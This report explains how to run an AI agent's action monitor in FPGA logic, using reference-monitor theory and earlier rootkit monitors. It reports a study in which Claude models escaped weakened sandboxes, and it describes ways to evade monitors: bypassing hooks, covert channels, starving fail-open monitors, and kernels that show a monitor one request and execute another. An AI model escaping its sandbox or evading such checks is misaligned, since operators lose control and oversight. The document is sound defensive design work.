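# Running an AI agent's action monitor in separate programmable logic: what on-chip isolation protects and what shared hardware exposes

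## The monitor, the chip and the four things to protect

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling online services. An action monitor inspects the agent's outputs and its requests to act, and can record, delay or block them. The monitor is usually software running on the same processor and under the same operating system as the agent. It can also be a circuit in programmable logic, the part of a chip whose circuits the owner sets by loading a configuration file. The best-known chip with programmable logic is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA).

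In this arrangement, the main processor, the ordinary cores that run the operating system and the agent's software, does not run the monitor. On a well-configured chip, it cannot write to the monitor either. But when the processor and the programmable logic are on one chip, they share memory, buses, clocks and often a power supply. Hardware security researchers have shown, mostly on encryption circuits and image-recognition accelerators, that these shared parts can leak information and carry disturbances from one side to the other.

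### From model output to effect

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a program, send a message or use a service. A request to run a program might consist of the name of a shell tool and the command line to pass to it. A host program on the main processor extracts the request from the model's output, carries it out with the permissions of the host program's account, and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop repeats until the model's output contains no tool call.

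The host program carries out every request, so it is the natural place for a check. Many coding agents offer hooks there, which are points where the host program pauses and runs code supplied by someone else. Command Code's *deterministic hooks for non deterministic agents*, a vendor's blog post, describes one hook that fires before a tool runs and another that fires after it. In the post's example, a six-line shell script refused a command before the agent could execute it. The model received the reason like any other tool result and proposed an alternative. Because a refusal does not end the attempt, a monitor has to expect many variants of the same action during one task.

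Prempti, an experimental project from the team behind the open-source security tool Falco, is an example of a complete software monitor of this kind. In *Introducing Prempti*, Grasso describes a coding agent that a user has asked to tidy up a module. The agent reads a file containing an unexpected instruction, then tries to read from the directory that holds the user's login keys. Prempti's hook fires before the tool runs. A small program called the interceptor packs the request into an event containing the tool's name, the command, the file path and the agent's working directory. It sends the event to Falco's rule engine over a Unix socket, a channel between two processes on the same machine. The engine checks the event against its rules and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask, where "ask" leaves the decision to the user. The interceptor delivers the verdict, and the host program either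 runs the tool or tells the agent why it may not.

The rules are simple. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) reproduces one in its account of the project. That rule denies any shell command containing one of a short list of patterns for feeding downloaded content straight into a command interpreter. Others in the default set cover credential files, access outside the project directory, and attempts to switch off the agent's own sandbox (the restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach). In its default mode, Prempti is an in-line monitor, so an action must pass through it before taking effect. In a second mode, it evaluates and logs every call but blocks none. Grasso recommends using this mode to tune the rules before enforcing them.

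### Why the monitor falls with the operating system

Grasso acknowledges limits to this design. Prempti receives tool calls as the agent declares them. If the agent writes, compiles and runs a program, the rule engine receives the compile command and the program's name, but no information about what the program does once it starts. An agent can also bypass the hook if it finds a path that the hook does not cover.

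Another weakness is where the monitor runs. According to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, Prempti runs under the user's own account and keeps the user's custom rules in that account's home directory. The agent has the same user's permissions, so ordinary file permissions don't protect the monitor from it. The monitor relies instead on its own rules and any sandbox the user has put around the agent. This is a reasonable trade for a tool that anyone can install without administrator rights, and its developers tell users to pair it with sandboxing and system hardening. But Prempti is better suited to an agent that makes mistakes than to one that works against it.

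Moving the monitor to a separate account or into the operating system's kernel makes it harder to defeat. Falco's kernel instrumentation, for example, records the system calls that programs make, including compiled programs. But the kernel also controls which memory each process can access, when it runs, and what data it receives over sockets. Even if the monitor has no bugs, anyone who controls the kernel can alter its rules in memory, leave it waiting forever, or show it one request and execute another.

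There is now some evidence for this concern. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave recent Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, they reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models did. This doesn't show that the models could take over a kernel, but it bears on whether a monitor should rely on the agent staying where its operator put it.

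### The chip

An FPGA system-on-chip puts processor cores and programmable logic on one chip. The programmable logic is a large grid of small lookup tables, storage cells and switchable wires. A configuration file sets what each table computes and how the wires connect, and the grid then behaves as a circuit. A monitor built this way is not an operating system process, so the scheduler cannot suspend it. It also does not need to fetch instructions from memory that the operating system manages, though storing the monitor's rules or working data there loses some of that benefit.

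*Remote Security Threats and Protection of Modern FPGA-SoC Architectures* (Gross, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, describes the general layout of these chips. The cores and the logic share the chip with a small memory suited to sensitive data, and a much larger memory sits in separate DDR chips. Peripherals handle input and output, encryption and bulk data transfers. AXI, a bus standard from the processor designer Arm, connects all these parts, so the cores and the logic reach the same memories over the same interconnect.

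Gross used two Xilinx chip families. The older Zynq-7000 has two Arm Cortex-A9 cores. Each core has its own first-level caches (small, fast stores for recently used data and instructions), and the two share a 512 kB second-level cache. The newer Zynq UltraScale+, in the variant Gross used, has four Cortex-A53 cores, two smaller cores for real-time work and a graphics processor. Both families have 256 kB of on-chip memory, which easily holds a list of patterns like Prempti's but is very small for a machine-learning model. A sophisticated monitor may well depend on the external memory that the agent's software also uses.

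The newer family also has many more circuits for isolating parts of the chip from each other, including eight memory protection units, which allow or refuse an access based on the component that issued it and the address it targets. On the Zynq-7000 board that Gross used, and on others with the same chip, the cores and the programmable logic share one power delivery network, which consists of the regulators, wiring and capacitors that supply voltage to the chip. A memory protection unit has no effect on this electrical connection.

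### What a monitor has to satisfy

The standard test for this kind of security mechanism dates from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked for a research plan. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did nothing about what the panel called the malicious user, who has a legitimate account and may write and run programs. The panel warned that such a user could modify the operating system and so suspend its controls. An AI agent is in much the same position, since its operator has given it an account, a shell and often credentials, which it could misuse.

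The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Under this concept, a mechanism checks every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what its user may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

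- It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that an attacker can alter guarantees nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs runs without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

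Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism would have been far too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including supporting software. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson cited several successful penetration exercises.

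The same reasoning applies to a hook-based action monitor. A program the agent has compiled runs without further checks, so the monitor is not always invoked. Its rule engine may be small, but it is only as trustworthy as the kernel beneath it, and a mechanism that includes the kernel is again too big to verify.

Programmable logic helps most with preventing tampering, because it moves the monitor outside the kernel's control. It also helps keep the monitor small, because a circuit can run without an operating system, although the owner still has to trust the design tools that turned a description of the circuit into a configuration file. It helps least with ensuring that the check always takes place, because even a well-protected circuit can't stop an action that doesn't have to pass through it. Anderson's panel was already considering this general kind of separation when it recommended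 evaluating a design that spread the operating system's functions over physically segregated machines.

### Four properties

Two of Anderson's three requirements become properties that an attacker might try to break. Being tamper-proof becomes integrity, and always being invoked becomes complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses that term for checking every access to every object. The third requirement, smallness, instead limits what the designer may build, and it is the reason anyone can believe that the other two hold. An action monitor also needs two properties that Anderson's requirements do not include.

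| Property | Meaning | What its loss looks like for one tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody but the owner can alter the monitor | A changed rule lets through a command that the owner had forbidden |
| Complete mediation | No action can bypass the monitor | The action takes effect by a path that the monitor does not cover |
| Availability | Nobody can starve or stop the monitor | The request times out, and the outcome depends on what the host program does next |
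| Confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the monitor's rules and workings | The agent knows in advance which wording will pass |

Availability needs protection because some agents run a tool even if the hook process dies or times out, according to the project page of agentseam, a software package for writing hooks. With such an agent, stopping the monitor has the same effect as getting its approval. A fail-closed design prevents this by keeping actions blocked when the monitor stops or gives no answer. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access requires explicit permission. However, it also lets anyone who can slow the monitor down halt the agent's legitimate work, and an operator who faces repeated stoppages has a strong incentive to switch the monitor off.

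Confidentiality is the most debatable of the four. Saltzer and Schroeder also argue for open design, meaning that protection should not depend on an attacker's ignorance of how the mechanism works. Prempti follows this principle, with rules written as readable text and a reason given to the agent for each refusal. Secrecy adds almost nothing to a rule that blocks a whole directory, because an agent that knows the rule still cannot open the files. The argument for openness is weaker for checks that approximate what they are meant to catch, such as a list of text patterns or a guard model (a machine-learning model that judges whether an output or action is acceptable). An agent with a copy of either could test versions of an action privately and submit only one that passes. A monitor may also hold a cryptographic key for signing its log, and whoever reads that key can forge entries. The value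 of confidentiality therefore depends on the monitor's design.

### The threat, and three terms for it

From here on, we assume that all software on the main processor, including the operating system, is untrusted and that the monitor's owner controls the programmable logic. The first assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Most agents never gain control of a kernel, but if the monitor survives that worst case, nobody has to estimate how likely it is. In practice, the owner has to make the second assumption true by restricting who can load a configuration. The second assumption also excludes some real dangers, such as an attacker with physical access to the board or a hidden function in a circuit design bought from a third party.

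Even under this assumption, untrusted software can reach the monitor indirectly, through whatever the two sides share. A side channel leaks information unintentionally through timing, power use or another physical effect. For instance, if a monitor takes longer over some requests than others, the delay may reveal something about its rules, so side channels mainly threaten confidentiality. A covert channel is deliberate communication between a cooperating sender and receiver over a path not designed to carry data. It threatens complete mediation, because data sent this way never appears in a tool call. Contention is the delay that arises when two parts of a system try to use the same resource at once, such as the external memory. It mainly affects availability, though the delays can also serve as a side channel or a covert channel.

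Published research on these chips needs careful reading because much of it assumes that the attacker is in the programmable logic and the victim is on the processor. In that setting, Gross got past the chip's memory isolation and made programs on a Cortex-A9 core compute wrong results by pulling down the shared supply voltage. An agent can't use those attacks if the monitor's owner controls the logic. They show that the two halves of the chip are coupled, but not how strongly software on the cores could disturb a circuit in the logic. Gross's covert channel is closer to the case of a monitor because it runs from the processor to the logic. Software on the cores varied the supply voltage, and a circuit in the FPGA read the variations as data. However, Gross designed that circuit to detect these variations, and an action monitor would not be designed to do so.

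## How a monitor outside the processor sees and blocks actions

Moving a monitor off the main processor protects it from the operating system, but the monitor can then no longer rely on the operating system's support. A hook like Prempti's receives each tool call as a record with a tool name and a command, whereas a monitor outside the processor has only memory contents, bus signals and outgoing data to work with. What it can do depends on where it connects to these.

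Hardware researchers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, mostly to detect rootkits. A rootkit is software that an intruder installs to stay hidden on a machine, often by altering the kernel. The monitors in this research check whether the kernel has been altered. None of them evaluates tool calls, so we can infer little about AI agents from their detection rates. The lessons about where to place a monitor apply much better to agents, especially the difference between an in-line monitor and an observing monitor, which only watches memory or traffic.

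### Reading memory at intervals

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) describes a monitor on a plug-in card with its own processor and memory. The card read a desktop PC's main memory over the PCI bus, the usual connection for add-in cards at the time, without going through the kernel.

In each round of checks, the card fetched the kernel's program code, the code of any loaded kernel modules (add-ons such as device drivers) and the system call table, which lists the location of the kernel's routine for each service a program can request. For each region, it computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and compared it with one taken when the owner believed the machine was clean. The card reported any difference over a separate cable to a second computer, where an administrator decided whether the cause was a rootkit or an ordinary driver update.

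Copilot detected all twelve rootkits in the test, each within 30 seconds of installation. Checking every 30 seconds reduced a web server's throughput by 0.84%. Checking every five seconds reduced it by 3.8%, and checking continuously reduced it by 13.5%, probably because the card and the server were competing for the memory and the bus.

The separate cable matters because an intruder who controlled the PC could have suppressed any report sent through it. The intruder could still switch the PC off or keep resetting the card, so the second computer also alerted the administrator if reports stopped arriving. A monitor that only observes cannot be strictly fail-closed, because it cannot block actions, but its owner can at least treat missing reports as a warning.

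Copilot's card could not pause the processor or read its registers, so Petroni and colleagues concede that it can never guarantee that bad code has not run. It can also miss a change that an intruder makes and reverses between two checks. The researchers considered 30 seconds a cautious interval for rootkits, because intruders typically return to a machine days or weeks after breaking in. But a tool call may be over in milliseconds, so checks 30 seconds apart cannot reliably catch one.

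Copilot's method is better suited to guarding a software action monitor, whose code should rarely change. It works best if the monitor is inside the kernel, because Copilot relied on Linux keeping kernel memory permanently in RAM and most of it at predictable addresses, whereas Linux may move an ordinary program's memory to disk. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues later used the same general approach in *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, which checks a system's integrity from a coprocessor that Intel machines already contain.

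### Watching the bus

Vigilare, first published in 2012, replaced periodic reads of memory with continuous monitoring. *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017), a doctoral thesis from Seoul National University, describes its two parts. The snooper is a circuit that receives a copy of all traffic on the bus between the processor and the memory. It discards the reads and compares the address of each write with the boundaries of regions that should never change after startup, such as the kernel's code and the system call table. Writes to those regions go into a queue for the verifier, a small computer with its own memory. The first prototype counted any write to those regions as an attack, so the verifier did not need to analyze the writes further.

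For comparison, Moon built a snapshot monitor on the same hardware and tested both monitors with an attack that changed the system call table and restored it after a set time. Vigilare detected every change and caused no discernible slowdown. With one snapshot per second, the snapshot monitor detected about half of the changes that lasted 500 milliseconds and at most 5% of those that lasted less than 50 milliseconds. Taking a snapshot every 50 milliseconds improved detection, but it reduced the machine's memory performance by 17.5% on average and still missed some of the shortest changes.

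Moon also built a version on a Zynq chip with a Cortex-A9 processor, the type of core in Gross's older boards. The monitor ran at only 20 MHz, while the processor ran at 666 MHz. The monitor kept up because the cache writes to memory in whole lines, so the snooper needed only one address from each line. This is encouraging because programmable logic generally runs at much lower clock speeds than processor cores.

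Many important parts of the kernel change constantly for legitimate reasons, so the address of a write to them is not enough to show whether the write is malicious. *KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) had the snooper also check the value being written and discard the write if that value was on a list of known good values. If the value was not enough to decide either, the verifier ran a routine that read related parts of memory.

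KI-Mon's main example is the kernel's list of loaded modules. Many rootkits load as a module and then remove themselves from the list, but a module also leaves the list when an administrator unloads it. When a new module appeared, KI-Mon took a fingerprint of its code, waited 30 milliseconds, and checked whether the module had left the list while its code was still in memory. It detected the attack in all 100 trials. A snapshot monitor detected it in 4 trials when it read the list a thousand times a second, and in 70 at its maximum rate of over ten thousand reads a second.

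KI-Mon's queue held up to 16 events, and the snooper dropped new ones when the queue was full. In an action monitor, each dropped event would be an unchecked action. A fail-closed design would have to make the processor wait until the queue had room, which a monitor that only observes cannot do.

Moon did build one variant that could block. Every write to memory passed through the monitoring circuit, which held it for one clock cycle while checking the address and stopped forbidden writes from reaching memory. The memory took twelve cycles to respond and most of the checking overlapped with that wait, so the benchmarks showed no slowdown. Blocking can evidently add very little delay when the check is a comparison of addresses. But this circuit blocks individual memory writes, and a tool call does not correspond to any one write at a known address.

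### Writes that stay in the cache

A bus watcher can detect a write only when it reaches the bus, and most modern processors delay sending it there. In a write-back cache, a write changes only the cached copy at first. The cache sends the new contents to memory later, typically when it needs the space. If software changes a value and then changes it back before that happens, the intermediate value never appears on the bus. KI-Mon avoids the problem by assuming a write-through cache, which passes on every write at once. The Cortex-A9 system that Moon monitored has a 512 kB write-back cache.

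The delay does little harm when the watched region should never change. Moon points out that most caches write a modified line back to memory even if software has restored its original contents, so the monitor still raises an alarm, but later. The delay does far more harm to checks like KI-Mon's, which depend on receiving each change in turn.

One remedy is to force the cache to write everything back to memory at regular intervals. 이 (2016), in *Extraction of Host Internal Information for External Hardware Security Monitors*, tested this against a faster version of the module-hiding attack. Detecting every attempt required doing this every 30 microseconds, which slowed the system by up to 84%.

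Lee, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Extrax*, instead took their information from a point before the cache. Many processors have a debug interface that lets engineers follow a program's instructions and memory accesses as it runs. Extrax is a circuit that connects this interface to a bus-watching monitor, so the monitor receives accesses even if the data never leaves the cache. The circuit translates the virtual addresses that programs use into physical ones. It also filters out irrelevant accesses early, because the core makes far more accesses than ever reach the bus. With Extrax, the monitor detected attacks that earlier bus watchers could not, and the paper reports almost no effect on the processor's performance.

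Tool calls are very vulnerable to this problem because a typical request is only a few hundred bytes long, and the host program can assemble, parse and act on it within a cache roughly a thousand times that size. A bus watcher might receive the text late, in pieces, or not at all if the program soon reuses the same memory. A coherent port, which gives programmable logic access to memory through the processor's caches, would return the current contents, but only when the logic issued a read, so it has the same weakness as snapshots. Sharing caches also creates timing leaks. Extrax is a better fit where the processor supports it, but debug interfaces differ in the signals they expose, and the owner of a finished chip cannot add missing ones.

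### From raw memory to a tool call

Even a monitor that received every byte would have to work out which bytes were a request to run a command. Researchers call this problem the semantic gap, and Lee and colleagues describe it in their KI-Mon paper as an innate weakness of external monitors. To inspect one list in the kernel, KI-Mon had to walk the host's page tables, which record where each virtual address lies in physical memory. It then had to fetch the raw bytes and interpret them using the data structures of a particular kernel version. If a kernel update changes those structures, the monitor's rules need updating too.

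To recognise a tool call, the monitor would have to find the host program among the running processes, follow its page tables, locate the model's output, determine when the text was complete, and parse it. A new release of the host program could break any of these steps without anyone noticing.

Moving the monitor off the processor also doesn't stop a compromised kernel from showing the monitor one request and executing another, because nothing ties the bytes the monitor reads to the action the processor carries out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that KI-Mon is vulnerable to attacks that exploit this. Moon calls a related attack, which redirects the kernel's address translation, the most urgent problem left to solve.

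Another way to narrow the gap is to have software on the main processor report what it is doing. Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2018) did this for firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a machine, by adding code that reports the firmware's behaviour to a monitor on an isolated coprocessor. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a hook like Prempti's with its rule engine moved off the main processor. That would protect the rules from an agent that has its user's permissions. It would do much less against an attacker in the kernel, who could alter the hook's reports before they reached the monitor.

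### A gate in the path

If the monitor itself handles the outgoing data, the bytes it checks are the bytes that leave. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security*, designed a system called TrustGuard around this idea. A small chip, the Sentry, sits physically between the processor and all of its external interfaces. The design treats everything else in the machine as untrusted, including the processor, and lets output leave only if software signed by a trusted authority produced it correctly. It works in four steps:

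1. The processor runs the signed program and sends the Sentry a record of the run, including instruction results and the data it fetched from memory.
2. The Sentry repeats the instructions on its own circuits and compares the results. Because the record supplies the intermediate values, it can check several instructions at once, and so keep up with a faster processor.
3. The Sentry verifies the data from memory using cryptographic codes arranged in a tree. It stores the root of the tree internally, so it can detect tampering anywhere in the memory that the tree covers.
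4. Output waits in a buffer until every check that it depends on has succeeded. If a check fails, the output does not leave.

Zhang and colleagues measured the Sentry's effect on performance and energy use in gem5, a software simulator of computer hardware, using a single-core 2 GHz processor and a 1 GHz Sentry. Across 15 benchmark programs, the processor completed on average 27.9% fewer instructions per clock cycle when the link to the Sentry carried 8 GB per second, 15.2% fewer at 16 GB per second, and 14.2% fewer at 32 GB per second. The paper's figure of under 15% therefore depends on the 32 GB per second link. Energy use rose by 41% at 16 GB per second, and output waited an average of 56 nanoseconds before it could leave, which is negligible next to the time a network request takes.

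They also built the Sentry in an FPGA to find out how complex it would be. It took 3,543 lines of hardware description code, compared with 15,450 for an open-source processor with the kind of performance features that the Sentry leaves out. This is good evidence that a gate can be small enough to meet Anderson's requirement. The performance figures all come from simulation, so they don't measure a complete working system.

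TrustGuard does not guarantee availability, so a faulty or malicious processor can produce no valid output. Its threat model also excludes routes out of the machine that bypass the Sentry, covert and side channels through the Sentry (such as information encoded in energy-use patterns or long delays), and flaws in the signed software.

The last of these exclusions matters most for AI agents. The Sentry would release a payment that the model should never have requested, as long as the host program that sent it was properly signed and ran without error. An action monitor can occupy the Sentry's position, but it must check whether the action itself is acceptable. Such a monitor may be easier to build because it doesn't need the execution record, which TrustGuard gets from a modified processor and which the cores on an existing FPGA system-on-chip do not provide. For future work, Zhang and colleagues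 suggest having a small trusted program validate the results of a large untrusted one, with the Sentry verifying only the small program. A rule engine for tool calls could be that small program.

The table sets out how each design fares on the four properties that an action monitor needs.

| Design | Integrity | Complete mediation | Availability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | The card can refuse configuration changes from the host | None; it reads memory every 30 seconds | A second computer notices missing reports | The card can refuse configuration reads from the host |
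| Vigilare | It has its own processor and memory | It catches bus writes to fixed regions; only the in-line variant blocks them | The host cannot interrupt the verifier | The host cannot read its memory |
| KI-Mon | The host has no connection through which to alter it | It checks bus writes to chosen regions but blocks none | It drops events when its queue is full | It keeps its working data in private memory |
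| TrustGuard's Sentry | It is a separate chip, simple enough to be a candidate for formal verification | It covers all explicit output through the Sentry | No guarantee; output stops if checking stops | The design is open, and only its key is secret |

### One payment, two monitors

Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers requests a payment of 4,800 euros for an invoice. The company's bank accepts only payment orders with a valid digital signature, and the signing key exists only inside an in-line gate in programmable logic.

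The host program passes the order to the gate, which first copies it into memory that the main processor cannot write to, so that software cannot swap in another order after the check. The gate then checks that the account is on a list of approved suppliers, that the amount is within a limit, and that it has not already signed an order for this invoice. If all three checks pass, the gate signs its own copy and returns it to the host program, which sends it to the bank over the ordinary network. The bank then verifies the signature.

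An attacker who controls the kernel can delay or discard this order. Changing the account number would invalidate the signature, and resending the order would achieve nothing if the bank rejects repeated order numbers. If the gate stops working, it signs nothing and the bank makes no payment, whatever the host program does. This fails closed more dependably than trusting a host program to treat a missing answer as a refusal.

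The gate could instead control the machine's only network connection. It would then cover every action sent over the network, including those whose recipients don't check signatures. But connections to banks are normally encrypted, and if the host program did the encrypting, the gate would receive unreadable data. To inspect the actions, the gate would have to run the encrypted connection itself, which takes considerably more logic.

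Neither kind of gate has to search the host's memory, but both must still interpret what they approve. Payment orders are easy to interpret because they consist of a few fixed fields. With a shell script, a gate would have the same trouble that Prempti has with compiled programs. Even for payments, these checks cannot establish that the invoice is genuine.

Now suppose the company has an observing monitor instead, and the signing key is in the host program's memory. At best, the monitor recognises the order as the host program prepares it. A 500-byte order takes about 4 microseconds to leave over a gigabit network link. KI-Mon's check of a single suspicious module used about 15 milliseconds of processor time, nearly 4,000 times as long. KI-Mon ran on a slow prototype and a modern monitor would be much faster, but nothing would hold the payment until the check finished.

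The alarm can still be useful, because staff might persuade the bank to recall the payment and can suspend the agent before it makes another. The value of a monitor that only observes therefore depends on whether the action can be undone in time. Sending a password to a stranger, for example, can't be undone.

### Other routes to the outside

The gate in this example protects the company's money only if the agent has no other way to pay. The same machine might hold an old bank key that nobody revoked, or a company card number saved in a web browser. The agent might also have an email account from which it could ask a colleague to make the transfer. In each case, the money leaves without a request reaching the gate, even though the gate's rules are unchanged and its log is accurate. Write protection guarantees that the gate applies its rules correctly to the requests it receives, but it doesn't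 stop payments that bypass the gate.

The sandbox escapes that O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe make this a realistic danger. It is also easy to overlook on an FPGA system-on-chip, where a network controller on the processor's side can send data without crossing the programmable logic. To make the gate the only route, the owner has to run the network connection through the logic and block the processor's access to every other port and wireless device. A gate in a separate box on the only network cable is simpler to reason about. Other options are to put the monitor on a network card or to use Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for isolating AI models.

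Blocking actions is easier when the monitor holds a signing key than when it controls a cable. For bank payments, the owner does not need to find every path by which data could leave the machine, because the bank will reject an unsigned order however it arrives. The owner has fewer things to check, such as whether the bank also accepts card payments, telephone instructions or orders signed with an older key. This works only when recipients agree to require a signature, so it cannot stop an agent from sending confidential files to a server that accepts data from anyone.

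## Which checks fit in programmable logic

The payment gate needed only three simple checks, on the account, the amount and the invoice. Other actions are harder to assess. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) surveys the controls that now exist for AI agents, which range from rules on tool names and arguments, through trained classifiers that screen text, to guard models that reason about a whole sequence of actions. Checks that have to interpret more need more memory and time.

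Memory is usually the tighter limit. The 256 kB of on-chip memory in Gross's chips is on the processor side, but the programmable logic has its own memory blocks. In the ZU5EV, a mid-sized chip in the Zynq UltraScale+ family, the logic has 5.1 megabits (Mb) of block RAM, 18.0 Mb of a denser type called UltraRAM, and up to 3.5 Mb from lookup tables used as storage (Xilinx, 2022). That gives the monitor up to 26.6 Mb, or about 3.3 megabytes, for everything it stores on the chip.

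### Rules on names, arguments and rates

A fixed rule compares parts of a request with values the owner has chosen. It can restrict an agent to certain tools, keep file paths inside one directory, cap the size of a payment, or limit the number of calls per minute. Rules can also cover the order of calls, such as forbidding outgoing email after the agent has opened a customer database. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes several systems that do this with temporal logic, a formal notation for the order in which events may happen. It argues that symbolic rules can give the guarantees that cautious businesses need, because a rule always returns the same answer for the same input.

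A rule cannot assess purpose, so the payment gate could still approve a forged invoice. Toyoda and colleagues cite several published attacks in which the agent stayed within its authority but the action was still harmful. They know of only one published test in which attackers adapted their methods to a rule-based monitor. The defence held, but the test used a single attack template, so it provides little evidence of how well the defence would withstand a persistent attacker.

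These checks need little memory. A list of 1,000 bank accounts at 34 characters each takes 34 kB. A record of 10,000 paid invoices, each stored as a 32-byte fingerprint, takes 320 kB. Together they fill about a tenth of the ZU5EV's on-chip memory. A simple rate limit needs only a counter and a timer for each tool.

Fixed rules are also very fast. *A High-Throughput FPGA Architecture for Real-Time TCP-SYN Scan Detection* (2026) reports a circuit that recognises network scanning programs by telltale values in packet headers. The circuit checks each set of values with a small tree of lookup tables. It evaluates all the trees at once, so the result takes two clock cycles, or 10 nanoseconds, regardless of the number of trees. Eighteen trees used about 0.5% of the lookup tables on a large Versal chip, which had room for over 2,000 trees. The circuit's results matched those of a software version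 on an eight-hour recording of real traffic.

Only part of this speed carries over to tool calls, because a tool call is text of varying length that the monitor has to parse before checking, while packet headers keep each field in a known place. A circuit that read one character per clock cycle at 200 MHz would need 2.5 microseconds for a 500-character request, which is less than the 4 microseconds needed to send the same request over a gigabit link.

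Predictability may matter more than speed here. *SADRA* (2026), a design for permission checks on programmable network cards, points out that a fixed pipeline has a bounded delay that doesn't depend on how busy the host is. That bound lets the owner of an action monitor set a short timeout and treat any late answer as a fault.

### Patterns and small classifiers

Pattern matching searches the text of a request for known signs of an attack. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a software monitor that combines pattern matching with fixed rules, and the paper's results are a useful baseline for any hardware version. The monitor first extracts all text from a tool call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input, shell tricks and the paths of sensitive files. It then applies the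 owner's policies and a limit of 100 requests per minute for each agent. Finally, it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test suite and raised six false alarms on 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries whose conditions contained the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest making exceptions for particular tools to reduce these false alarms.

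Aegis's perfect score is limited evidence that it would catch other attacks. Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from documented techniques, the same kind of knowledge people use to write detection patterns, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of all attacks, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

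Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These times include the round trip to a separate checking service. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to produce its output, so few users would notice if a circuit did the matching a thousand times faster. The main reason to move such a check into programmable logic is to protect it. Aegis intercepts calls by modifying the agent's client software while it runs, and Yuan and colleagues state that it does not defend against calls that bypass that software.

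A hardware pattern matcher typically works as a state machine. Each incoming character moves it from one state to another, and certain states mean a pattern has matched. The simplest version stores a table with an entry for every combination of state and character. With 1,000 states, 256 possible characters and 10 bits to name the next state, the table takes about 2.6 Mb, a tenth of the ZU5EV's memory. With 10,000 states, it takes about 36 Mb and no longer fits. Designers can compress the table or build the states from storage cells in the logic, which uses circuits instead of memory.

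*Hyperflex* (2025), which proposes a faster software matcher, lists three drawbacks of hardware matchers: high cost, too little memory for large rule sets, and the need to redesign the hardware when the algorithm changes. It also says most real systems still match patterns on ordinary processors. An action monitor with a few dozen patterns avoids the memory problem, but its owner will want to add patterns as new attacks appear. *Dryas* (2026), a small filter engine for FPGAs, lets users change the patterns easily. Its developers used it to analyse live traffic between a processor and an FPGA. In a monitor, the mechanism for changing patterns would need as much protection as the circuit itself.

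A pattern still matches only how a request is written, so it can miss a command phrased another way or flag harmless text that contains a suspicious phrase. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort data into categories, can generalise beyond exact wording, but they also make errors. *JavelinGuard* (2025), a study of small classifiers for detecting attacks on language models, notes that classifiers can flag harmless inputs because they contain certain trigger words.

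How well a classifier works depends heavily on how much of the agent's history it receives. *FSNIC* (2026) tested intrusion detection on an FPGA network card. A classifier that combined information from eight consecutive packets detected attacks much better than one that looked at each packet alone, but raised slightly more false alarms. Network packets are a loose analogy for tool calls, but the problem is similar, since reading a customer file and then sending an email may be a leak even if each action is routine on its own. Storing the last eight tool calls at 500 bytes each would take only 4 kB.

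The classifier itself takes far more memory. At 4 bits per parameter (the numbers that a model learns in training), the ZU5EV's on-chip memory could hold about 7 million parameters if it held nothing else. That is ample for a classifier that works on a few dozen numerical features, as many network classifiers do, but too little for most classifiers that work on language. BERT-base, a common starting point for text classifiers, has about 110 million parameters and would need 440 Mb.

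### Guard models and on-chip memory

A guard model can use context that rules and patterns miss. Given the user's request and the agent's proposed action, it can assess whether the action serves the request. LlamaFirewall, one of the systems in Toyoda and colleagues' survey, includes a check of this kind against the agent's stated goal. A guard model can also apply a policy written in ordinary language, such as a ban on sharing unpublished financial results, without a list of the forms such a leak might take. But its answer is a prediction, so nobody can prove that it will refuse every forbidden action, and text that the agent supplies may sway it.

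A guard model with one billion parameters is fairly small for a model that has to follow written instructions. At 4 bits each, its parameters take 4 billion bits, or 0.5 gigabytes (GB). The table compares this with the on-chip memory of three chips. The figure for the largest one comes from the *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026) by AMD, which now owns Xilinx.

| Chip | On-chip memory in the logic | 4-bit parameters that would fit |
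|---|---|---|
| Zynq UltraScale+ ZU5EV | 26.6 Mb | About 7 million |
| Zynq UltraScale+ ZU19EG, the largest in its family | 80.4 Mb | About 20 million |
| Largest Versal Premium chip | 1,116 Mb | About 280 million |

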